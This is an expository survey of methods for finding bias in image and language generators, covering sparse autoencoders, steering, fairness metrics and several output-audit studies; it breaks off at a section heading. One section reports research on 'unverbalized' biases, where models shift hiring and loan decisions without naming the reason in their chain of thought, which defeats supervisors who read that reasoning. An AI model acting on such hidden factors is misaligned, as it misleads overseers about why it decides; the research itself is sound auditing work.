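# Automatic discovery of interpretable concepts in generative models for bias detection

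## What a concept inside a generative model is, and what counts as bias

A generative model learns from a large collection of images or texts and then produces new ones, usually in response to a written prompt. Its output is often skewed. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, prompted four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "a photo of a scientist", and men made up 82% to 99% of the scientists, depending on the version. Anyone who already suspects a skew like this can find it by counting. Automatic concept discovery is a set of methods for finding skews that nobody suspected. Its users search a model's internal computations for concepts without listing them in advance. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "female doctor" or "palm tree".

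Most of the experiments use small models whose weights anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion for images and Google's Gemma 2 for text, because researchers need the weights to read a model's internals. The results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### How the models work, and where their activations sit

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. In training, an algorithm takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise over many steps until nothing recognisable remains. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the noisy image at step $t$ as a random draw with mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A neural network learns to predict the noise in this image. To make a new image,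 the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that influence every step. Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different image each time, so we can measure how often a property appears.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Here too, the same prompt can lead to many outputs.

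Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer. In a language model, every token has its own vector of activations at every layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Image models of the Stable Diffusion type mostly use a U-net, which squeezes the image down to a coarse grid and then expands it again, and each position on the grid has a vector. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) recorded activations on a 16 × 16 grid in SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. Each image gave 256 vectors at each point in the network where they measured, so 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors per point.

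Researchers also choose what to record. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models and of parts of many image models, each layer adds an update to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers can record this sum, a single layer's update, or the neurons inside a layer, all without disturbing the model. They have far more access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

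### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Concept discovery therefore requires more than matching each neuron to one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in an older vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

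The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial properties into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping storage causes interference between properties, but only rarely if they seldom occur together.

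*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons store three colours. Red can be the vector (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue, while the second's rises with green and falls with blue. Each colour has its own direction, even though neither neuron represents a single colour.

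From here on, a direction means a vector in the space of activations, where moving along the vector strengthens or weakens some property of the output. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender.

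Storing three colours in two neurons makes some inputs indistinguishable. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) both produce the activations (1/3, 0). This ambiguity disappears only if no more than two colours are ever present at once. Sparsity, the condition that few properties are active on any one input, makes it possible to recover the properties from the activations.

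It is less certain how far real networks follow this picture. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some interpretable properties have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a single on/off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely things comes next. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one of the four and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training, which lowers the loss, favours the neuron with two meanings. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare properties as the natural candidates for superposition and frequent ones as more likely to get clean directions. This matters for bias because the attributes that a model seldom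 shows may then be among the hardest to isolate inside it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. Its input is an activation vector $h$ from the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $s$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

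$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $W$s are tables of learned weights and the $b$s are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each input.

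Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. That alone would not make the list sparse, so the designer adds a sparsity rule. The older one is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all strengths, times a constant $\alpha$, to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i s_i.$$

The other rule, top-k, keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

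The three colour vectors can serve as a dictionary, with the encoder using the same vectors as its weights and all offsets set to zero. Green at strength 0.8 has the activation (−0.4, 0.69). Its dot products with the colour vectors are −0.4 for red, 0.8 for green and −0.4 for blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder multiplies the green vector by 0.8, which reproduces the original activation exactly. Yellow, made of red and green at strength 1 each, is reconstructed less accurately. Its activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs 0.5 for red and 0.5 for green, so the decoder returns a vector with the right direction but half the right length. The squared error is 0.25. Training would adjust the weights to reduce such errors on average. A top-k rule with $k=1$ would keep only one of the two colours, so yellow would be encoded as red alone or green alone.

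The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are, an effect Shu and colleagues call shrinkage bias. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the strength that minimizes the sum of reconstruction error and penalty for the green input above is 0.7, not 0.8, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Top-k avoids this but forces the same number of features onto simple and complicated inputs.

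Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The training uses no labels, so the SAE produces only numbered features, and a person or another model still has to work out which concept, if any, each one corresponds to. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but decided against it because a network may use properties nobody understands yet. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a list of suspected biases, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to repair the model by editing features.

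### Steering and ablation

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs by adding to, or rescaling, a direction or feature. In the simplest version the researcher picks a direction $d$ and a number $\beta$, replaces $h$ with $h + \beta d$ at some layer, and lets the model carry on from there. With an SAE, one can multiply a feature's strength instead. Shi and colleagues change the chosen strengths from $s$ to $s'$ and add only the difference to the activations:

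$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(s' - s).$$

Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore stays in place, which would not be so if $\hat h$ simply replaced $h$.

Ablation means removing a direction or feature, by setting it to zero or to a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes. In the colour example, ablating green from the pure green input removes it completely, leaving (0, 0). Ablating red from yellow leaves half the red behind, because the encoder gave red a strength of 0.5 instead of its true strength of 1. So if an output persists after a feature is ablated, the concept may be irrelevant to that output, or the feature may have captured only part of the concept.

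### What counts as bias

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, define generative bias as uneven probabilities of attribute values under one prompt. In symbols, a model is biased under prompt $c$ if there are two values $a_i$ and $a_j$ of an attribute for which

$$P(a_i \mid c) \neq P(a_j \mid c).$$

A dominant attribute appears in most outputs for the prompt. A rare attribute seldom appears, but its probability is above zero.

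Taken literally, the definition counts almost every model as biased, including one that draws 51% women or one that puts palm trees on most beaches. Unevenness is informative only when compared with a stated reference, which is the set of shares the output ought to have. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) reports that researchers mostly use either equal shares for all groups or the shares of a target population. In practice, the target is either the training data or a real population, such as a country's workforce.

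Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, introduced a measure that works with any of them. The Fairness Discrepancy (FD) is the Euclidean distance between the observed shares $p_i$ and the reference shares $r_i$:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2}.$$

Suppose a face generator produces 34% men and 66% women, and the reference is 50:50. Each share is off by 0.16, so the bias score is the square root of 0.16² + 0.16², or about 0.226. Shi and colleagues report this value for the face model P2 before any correction, and give its ratio of men to women in round numbers as 3:7. A score of zero means a perfect match. The maximum depends on the number of attribute values. Against equal shares, it is 0.71 for two values and 0.87 for four, so scores for gender and for race in four categories are not on the same scale.

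Later work often builds equal shares into the measure, as *Balancing Act* (2024) does, which makes the choice of reference easy to miss. That choice can determine whether a model counts as biased. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that women made up 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's images. The table compares that result with four references, using the workforce figure from Gupta and Brown.

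| Reference for "engineer" | Women in the reference | Gap in the output | FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | 0.57 |
| All training images of engineers | 25% | 15 points | 0.21 |
| US workforce | 16% | 6 points | 0.08 |
| Training images whose captions do not mention gender | 10% | none | 0 |

The last row needs explaining. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions of female mechanics state it, against 30% for male mechanics. Prompts in a bias test leave gender out, so it is fairer to compare them with captions that also leave it out. Across 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues first found that the model amplified the skew of its training data by 12.6 percentage points on average. The figure fell to 4.4 once they compared the prompts with similarly worded captions that did not mention gender, so most of the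 apparent amplification came from the mismatch between prompts and captions. The training data was still skewed, and Seshadri and colleagues remark that even a model that merely preserves the skew may be undesirable.

In occupations where women are the majority, the choice of reference can change whether a model counts as biased. When Gupta and Brown prompted Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for teachers, 55% of those it generated were women. That is 5 points from equality, within the sampling error of their test, but 19 points below the 74% in the US workforce. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion models more often reduce than amplify the majority in female-majority occupations, while image models almost always amplify it in male-majority occupations. "Reduced bias" in female-majority occupations means that the images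 show a larger share of men than the workforce has.

Even in a real population, the share of women depends on how the occupation is defined. Women are 48% of scientists in the US statistics, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A model that draws 18% women, the highest share among the four that Gupta and Brown tested, is 30 points too low for scientists in general but only 2 points too low for physicists. The problem is worse for "cleaner", which covers janitors (29% women) and housekeepers (89%). Gupta and Brown's figure of 46% is a weighted average of the two and is far from both. Their finding that the models underrepresent cleaners who are women still holds, because the models drew only 8% to 20% women, which is below the share in either occupation.

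Comparing a model's output with its training data shows how faithfully the model learned that data, but a faithful model can still be skewed. The diffusion model in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) produced 58% women after training on a face collection with about 56%. The model is nearly unbiased relative to its training data but biased relative to an equal split between women and men.

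The observed shares usually come from a classifier, so they include its labeling errors. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) models these errors to correct for them. In the earlier example, if a classifier mislabels one face in ten in each direction, a true split of 34:66 looks like 37:63, and the FD drops from 0.226 to 0.181 although the model is the same. Gupta and Brown checked their classifier by hand on 50 images, and it agreed with the reviewer on 48. That check is enough to trust a finding of 90% men, but not to settle a gap of two or three points.

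Whether a skew is harmful depends on the attribute and on how people use the images or texts. A run of male surgeons in a textbook can reinforce a stereotype, whereas palm trees on most beaches harm nobody, even if they may misrepresent some coasts. Shi and colleagues even see a use for deliberately skewed output, as a source of extra training images of groups that other datasets neglect. A model can also get the proportions right and still represent one group worse than another. Vérine and colleagues construct models that produce two groups in perfect proportion but imitate one almost exactly and the other very badly, with mismatch scores of 0.02 and 1.98. They also found gaps in quality between outputs about men and women in existing image and text models after forcing the proportions to match.

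### From a concept to a correction

Using discovered concepts against bias takes four steps. The first is to find candidate concepts, for instance by training an SAE on the model's activations. The second is to name them, commonly by looking at the inputs on which a feature is strongest or by pushing the model along the feature's direction and watching the output (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). The third is to test whether a named concept is connected to a skew, for instance by ablation or by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much a given internal change would alter the output. The fourth is to correct the model, usually by steering. Sreelatha and colleagues' system, RAIGen, concentrates on finding and naming rare attributes, while Shi and colleagues' system, DiffLens, continues through to correction. A mistake in one step can affect the later ones.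 If a feature named "female doctor" in fact responds to long hair above a white coat, strengthening it will produce long-haired doctors, and a classifier that relies on hair may count them as women.

Researchers disagree about how much of this sequence to rely on. Some think we should look for bias in a model's outputs, where people encounter it, while others think we should look inside the model. Some consider discovered concepts good enough to use for correcting a model, while others would use them only to suggest hypotheses to test separately. They differ on whether discovered concepts are stable and correctly named, whether a concept linked to a bias also causes it, whether examining the model's internals finds biases that output tests miss, and whether corrections still work on realistic tasks.

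## The case for finding bias in the outputs alone

People encounter a generative model through the images and text it produces. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's name, the applicant loses the loan whatever happened in the model's layers. On this view, the harm occurs in the output, so researchers should look for bias there. An output audit uses only what the model produces, while an internal audit also uses the model's activations.

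Output audits work on closed models. The companies behind the strongest systems let customers send prompts but don't release the weights, so an outsider cannot train an SAE on the activations but can count what appears in the outputs. The count also covers the product as people use it, including any hidden step that rewrites the prompt before the model receives it.

The same test is also easy to repeat on many models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) did this for public image generators, from general-purpose models to versions adapted for photographs, animation and art. The Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers share models, offered about 56,000 image generators at the time. To compare the internal features of even a hundred of them, a researcher would need a dictionary of features for each model and a way to match entries across dictionaries.

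An output audit also needs no theory of how networks store concepts. Auditors can count the female engineers in a model's outputs whether the model represents gender as one direction, several directions or something more complicated. The count does depend on a reference and a classifier, but so does any internal audit that ends by checking whether the outputs have changed.

Output audits have traditionally been limited because someone has to decide what to count. A test for gender and race will not reveal that a model puts palm trees on most beaches. Researchers have since automated the choice of what to count too, so the need for automatic discovery is not in itself a reason to look inside the model.

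### OpenBias and the open-set search

Open-set bias detection searches for biases without a predefined list of attributes. For image generators, it goes back to *OpenBias* (2024), by Moreno D'Incà and colleagues. Their method starts from ordinary image captions and has four steps.

First, a language model (Llama 2 7B) reads the captions and proposes attributes that could vary in the images. For a caption about a chef in a kitchen, it might propose the chef's gender, with a list of possible values and a question to ask about each image. The method discards attributes that the caption already specifies, because a red bus isn't evidence of bias when the caption asks for one. Second, the image generator produces several images for each caption from different random noise. Third, a visual question-answering model (LLaVA-1.5-13B) answers the question for each image by picking one of the listed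 values. Fourth, the method calculates each value's share of the answers and ranks the attributes by how uneven the shares are.

The ranking uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. For an attribute with $n$ possible values and shares $p_i$, the severity score is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}.$$

The score is 0 when all values have equal shares and 1 when every image has the same value. If 90% of the chefs are men and 10% are women, the score is 0.53. The score therefore measures bias relative to equal shares.

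The score also depends on the list of values. If the language model had listed a third gender value that the question-answering model never chose, the score would have risen from 0.53 to 0.70 with the same images and answers. This is because the same shares are further from an even three-way split than from an even two-way one. A position in the ranking therefore partly reflects how finely the language model divided the attribute.

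D'Incà and colleagues compute the score in two ways. One scores each caption's images separately and averages the results, while the other pools the images from all captions before scoring them. For example, if one caption yields only male chefs and another only female chefs, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 0. The first is better at revealing stereotypes tied to a situation, and the second is better at revealing an overall imbalance.

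The method found familiar gender, age and race biases in three versions of Stable Diffusion. It also found biases in attributes that no fairness checklist would have included, such as laptop brand and horse breed.

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023), a related system, examines one prompt at a time. It compares the prompt's images with images for counterfactual prompts, which change one attribute of the original. If the images for "a photo of a doctor" are much closer to those for "a photo of a male doctor" than to those for "a photo of a female doctor", the model defaults to male when the prompt leaves gender unstated. *TIBET* works with any image generator that accepts prompts, and it reports one score for the association with each counterfactual and another for the degree of bias.

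The main objection to OpenBias is that the language model proposing the attributes sees only captions, not images, so it can only propose attributes that the caption suggests. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts on which an image generator is biased, ran OpenBias on 200 prompts that its own method had flagged, and the proposal step ended with only 19 distinct attributes. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the material of the basket, then discarded both because the caption already specified them. For another caption, the images showed only a pair of socks, a narrow reading of the caption that OpenBias did not detect.

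*AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias, against 91.6% for its own method with ten examples. This probably overstates the difference, because the paper was evaluating its own method and tested on images that annotators had selected for containing the target biases, whereas OpenBias judges a whole set of outputs. But the test included details, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, for which OpenBias has no category. AutoDebias finds them because its model examines the images. It is still an output audit, so the weakness is in how OpenBias proposes attributes, not in output audits generally. Sreelatha and colleagues, comparing RAIGen with OpenBias, add that ranking attributes by unevenness draws attention to dominant ones and leaves rare ones unnamed.

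The question-answering model, LLaVA, is a second weak point. Its accuracy on race was only 55.9% when measured against FairFace, a standard reference for labelling faces by age, gender and race. Equally frequent errors in both directions make a skew look smaller, but one-sided errors can create one. If the model mistakes one woman in five for a man and never the reverse, an even split looks like 60:40. A high score for race may therefore reflect LLaVA's errors as much as Stable Diffusion's bias, so someone should check the images by eye before relying on the score.

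### Unmentioned biases in language models' decisions

When a language model screens job or loan applications, an auditor wants to know which attributes of an application change the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They count any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute as a bias, whether or not it is unfair. To detect a shift, they compare the model's decisions on the same application with and without the attribute changed. Generative bias, by contrast, concerns the shares of different kinds of output under a single prompt.

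They looked in particular for unverbalized biases, which change a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor who relied on reading it to catch unfair decisions would miss these biases.

The search starts with a set of inputs, such as 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions. A clustering algorithm sorts them into ten groups of similar inputs, and the program takes three from each. A language model receives these 30 inputs and lists attributes that might sway a biased evaluator. It does not receive any decisions by the model under test, so it cannot pick attributes to fit chance patterns in those decisions. For each attribute, it also writes one instruction for editing an input to strengthen the attribute and another for weakening it.

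Another language model applies the edits to produce pairs of inputs. One pair consists of the same résumé under the names "Allen Kelly (He/him)" and "Allison Kelly (She/her)". A third model then checks whether the edits changed anything else and discards the attribute if they often did. In the hiring task, 3 of the 260 proposed attributes were duplicates and 167 failed this check, which left 90. Résumé length failed because the shortened résumés had also lost accomplishments, so a preference for the longer ones could be reasonable.

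The program next drops any attribute that appears as a stated reason in more than 30% of the tested model's responses to the original inputs. It later applies the same limit to the pairs in which the decision changed. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count as stating a reason.

The remaining attributes go through McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose the decisions differ in 150 of 1,000 pairs, with 100 favouring the woman and 50 favouring the man. The effect is then 5 percentage points. If gender made no difference, each of the 150 pairs would be equally likely to favour the woman or the man, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts.

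Testing many attributes creates many chances for a false alarm. With 90 attributes that have no effect, the usual 5% threshold would produce four or five false alarms on average. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of attributes, giving 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. The split of 100 to 50 still passes, but a split of 90 to 60, which would be significant in a single test, does not.

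To save computation, the test runs in stages, starting with 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. Because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false alarm, the test requires stronger evidence in the early stages. After a quarter of the data, the test statistic must be twice as large as at the end. The program also stops testing an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together these rules save about a third of the computation needed to test everything in full.

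Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 in two sizes, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. The last four are closed, so outsiders could not have audited their internals. The tasks were hiring, loan approval with 2,500 applications, and university admission with 1,500. The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Some of the 52 come from testing the same attribute in different ways, and the table groups these together.

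| Task | Attribute that raised acceptance | Models affected | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name or pronouns | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black candidates | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language skills | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
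| Loans | Fluent English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender bias favoured women and every ethnic bias favoured minorities. One might expect the opposite, since Stable Diffusion tends to depict scientists as men. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for it.

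In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model treated the income as a sign of possible fraud in its reasoning and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Comparing the two responses exposes the pattern, which a fixed list of stereotypes or either response alone would have missed.

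Earlier researchers had found the gender and race effects in hiring by hand, but the effects of Spanish, English fluency and formal tone were new. Spanish may partly be a proxy for ethnicity. In a follow-up on four models with 200 pairs each, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. None of these differences remained significant after the full correction, so the ethnicity explanation is tentative.

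Some of the 52 findings are less secure than others. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size includes zero, even though the effect was significant under McNemar's test. This conflict is smaller than it seems, because the formula for the intervals treats the two halves of each pair as independent samples, which makes the intervals wider than a paired design requires. Repeated runs are more informative. Across five runs of the loan task on the smaller Gemma model, the search found a gender bias every time, biases for fluent English and formal tone four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice. Each bias had the same direction in every run where it appeared.

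Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases to see whether the search would find them. They instructed the larger Gemma model to favour or reject applicants based on an attribute without mentioning it. The search detected 34 of 40 such biases, and it correctly filtered out all 40 in a second set that the model was told to mention. This is good evidence that the testing stages work, at least for strong biases, since the instructions were always to approve one group and reject the other. It is not evidence about the proposing stage, because the planted attributes came from the list that the search had already proposed. As Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, the search cannot test for a bias that the language model does not propose. A person can add attributes to the list, but that helps only with biases that somebody already suspects.

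The filter for stated reasons also removes biases that appear openly in a model's responses. Fluent English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points on one model, far more than any effect in the table, but the filter removed it because 79% of the relevant responses gave it as a reason. An auditor who wants to find open biases as well as hidden ones would need to switch the filter off. The filter also relies on a language model, GPT-5-mini, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 84 of 100 examples. Its errors were mostly passing mentions labeled as reasons. Such errors removed all six planted biases that the search missed, along with some findings about Grok 4.1 Fast, whose responses often mention an applicant's background and then dismiss it as irrelevant.

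Paired edits can show that an attribute changes the decision, but not how. Changing a name may alter the model's guesses about gender, ethnicity and social class all at once. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that separating these effects would take more than an output audit.

### Inferring a model's prior from its answers

Some questions cannot be answered from the text provided. For example, a story might mention a grandfather and a grandson without indicating which of them was bad with phones. If a model is asked who was, the sensible reply is that there isn't enough information, and naming either person reveals a preference. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) contains many such questions, and its standard score compares how often a model gives the stereotyped answer with how often it gives the opposite one.

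A single score can hide different behaviour. One model might give the stereotyped answer 55% of the time, the opposite answer 35% of the time and "unknown" otherwise. Another might give the stereotyped answer 20% of the time and "unknown" otherwise. The gap between the stereotyped and opposite answers is 20 points for both models, although the first guesses 90% of the time and the second only 20%.

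To separate the two, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat a model's answers as the result of a prior, a set of probabilities that it brings to every question of a given type. They write the prior as a vector $u$ of log-ratios. For BBQ, $u$ has two entries: the logarithm of the probability of the stereotyped answer divided by that of "unknown", and the same for the opposite answer. The log-ratios $y_i$ that the model gives on question $i$ are then

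$$y_i = u + e_i + \eta_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence in the question and $\eta_i$ is random noise. The task is to work backwards from the $y_i$ to $u$.

Cheng and colleagues use only questions without evidence, so $e_i$ is zero. They assume normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and start from the assumption that $u$ is probably near zero, with a strength $\tau$. For $m$ questions, the most probable value is then

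$$u = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{m + \tau\sigma^2},$$

which is the average of the observed log-ratios, pulled slightly towards zero. With many questions, the pull hardly matters. In the experiments so far, the method is thus a careful way of averaging a model's preferences, with an estimate of the uncertainty. It would do more on questions that contain real evidence, where it could separate the prior from the effect of the text, but Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested that case.

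The first test of the method was a puzzle with no social content. Three small models were given random strings of letters and asked how many places the alphabet had been shifted to produce them. All 26 answers were equally reasonable, yet each model's answers were clearly skewed towards particular shifts. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability on one small shift, perhaps because the classical Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

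On BBQ, the same model had similar scores for disability and religion but different priors. For disability, it seldom answered "unknown" and spread its probability over both the stereotyped answer and the opposite one. For religion, it mostly answered "unknown", and its few guesses tended to follow the stereotype. The model therefore needs to be trained to answer "unknown" more often on disability questions, and to have the direction of its guesses corrected on religion questions.

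This output audit has stricter requirements than the others. It needs the probability of each possible answer, which providers of closed models do not always reveal. Every answer must also fit one of three categories fixed in advance, so the audit is not an open-set search, and only six of BBQ's nine social dimensions fit these categories directly. Cheng and colleagues present the prior as a summary of the model's behaviour and do not claim that the model stores it.

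### Comparing generated images with real ones

OpenBias and *Biases in the Blind Spot* both depend on a language model to guess what might be skewed. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a large dictionary of features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and compares how strongly each feature appears in real and generated images. The SAE works on the activations of DINOv2, a separate encoder that turns any image into vectors, so the method can be used on closed generators whose own activations are unavailable.

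Bohacek and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of images and captions from LAION-5B, the web collection the generators had trained on. They gave each caption to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, so that every real image had a generated counterpart from each model. They then ran all the images through DINOv2 and an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features. This type of SAE builds its directions from averages of real data to make them more stable between training runs.

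For feature $k$, let $\bar z_k$ be the average activation in the real images and $\bar z'_k$ the average in the generated ones. The score is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma(\bar z'_k - \bar z_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1, with equal averages giving 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, and they refer to both as conceptual blindspots.

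These thresholds correspond to differences in activation, not probabilities. A score of 0.9 requires $e^{-x} = 1/9$, so $x = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. A concept counts as exaggerated when its average activation is at least 2.2 units higher in the generated images, and as suppressed when it is at least 2.2 units lower. For the reported values, Bohacek and colleagues also apply a temperature of 0.8 to the sigmoid. If this means dividing the difference by 0.8, as is usual, the threshold is about 1.8.

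An average activation also combines how often a feature appears with how strongly it activates. A feature with strength 22 in a tenth of the images has the same average as one with strength 2.2 in all of them. A low score can therefore mean that the generator omits a concept or draws it in a weaker form, and the only way to tell which is to look at the images.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Few people would have thought to test for white space on documents, and a language model working from captions might not have proposed it either. Most of these skews are harmless in themselves, but the same procedure would apply to any concept in the dictionary.

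Suppression was the more pronounced tendency. The scores were negatively skewed in all four models, which means the tail was longer on the side of missing concepts. Skewness was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. Concepts that were rare in the real images also tended to have larger discrepancies than common ones, which suggests that the generators learn rare concepts less well.

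The models shared some blindspots. All four missed the white space on documents, for example, but only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, as expected from their similar design and training. Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). All four had trained on LAION-5B or data derived from it, so the training data cannot explain all of their blindspots.

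A low score might only reflect unusual captions, so Bohacek and colleagues checked two suppressed concepts directly. They had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each concept and generated five images per prompt. Kandinsky sometimes drew the string or the holder of a bird feeder but generally not the whole object, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could draw glossy DVD discs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally could not. Both results matched the scores, so in these two cases the method had found a real gap in what a model can draw. Two cases are too few to show how many of the other flagged concepts would pass the same check.

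The method does not rely on a language model's guesses, but it is limited by the encoder and its dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis will miss any concept that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. They trained the SAE on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, mostly animals and objects. The resulting dictionary may represent objects such as bird feeders well but differences between images of people less well.

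Feature discovery also leaves the features to be named separately. Bohacek and colleagues named their examples by hand, from the images and image regions where a feature was most active. They also tried using ChatGPT, showing it a picture of a ring on a wooden surface with a heatmap marking the wood as the active region. It described the ring, an error that would have led anyone who trusted it to report that the generator draws too many rings. More detailed instructions did not help, and ChatGPT named the wood only after they masked out the rest of the picture.

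## The case for looking inside the model, and its direction-finding methods

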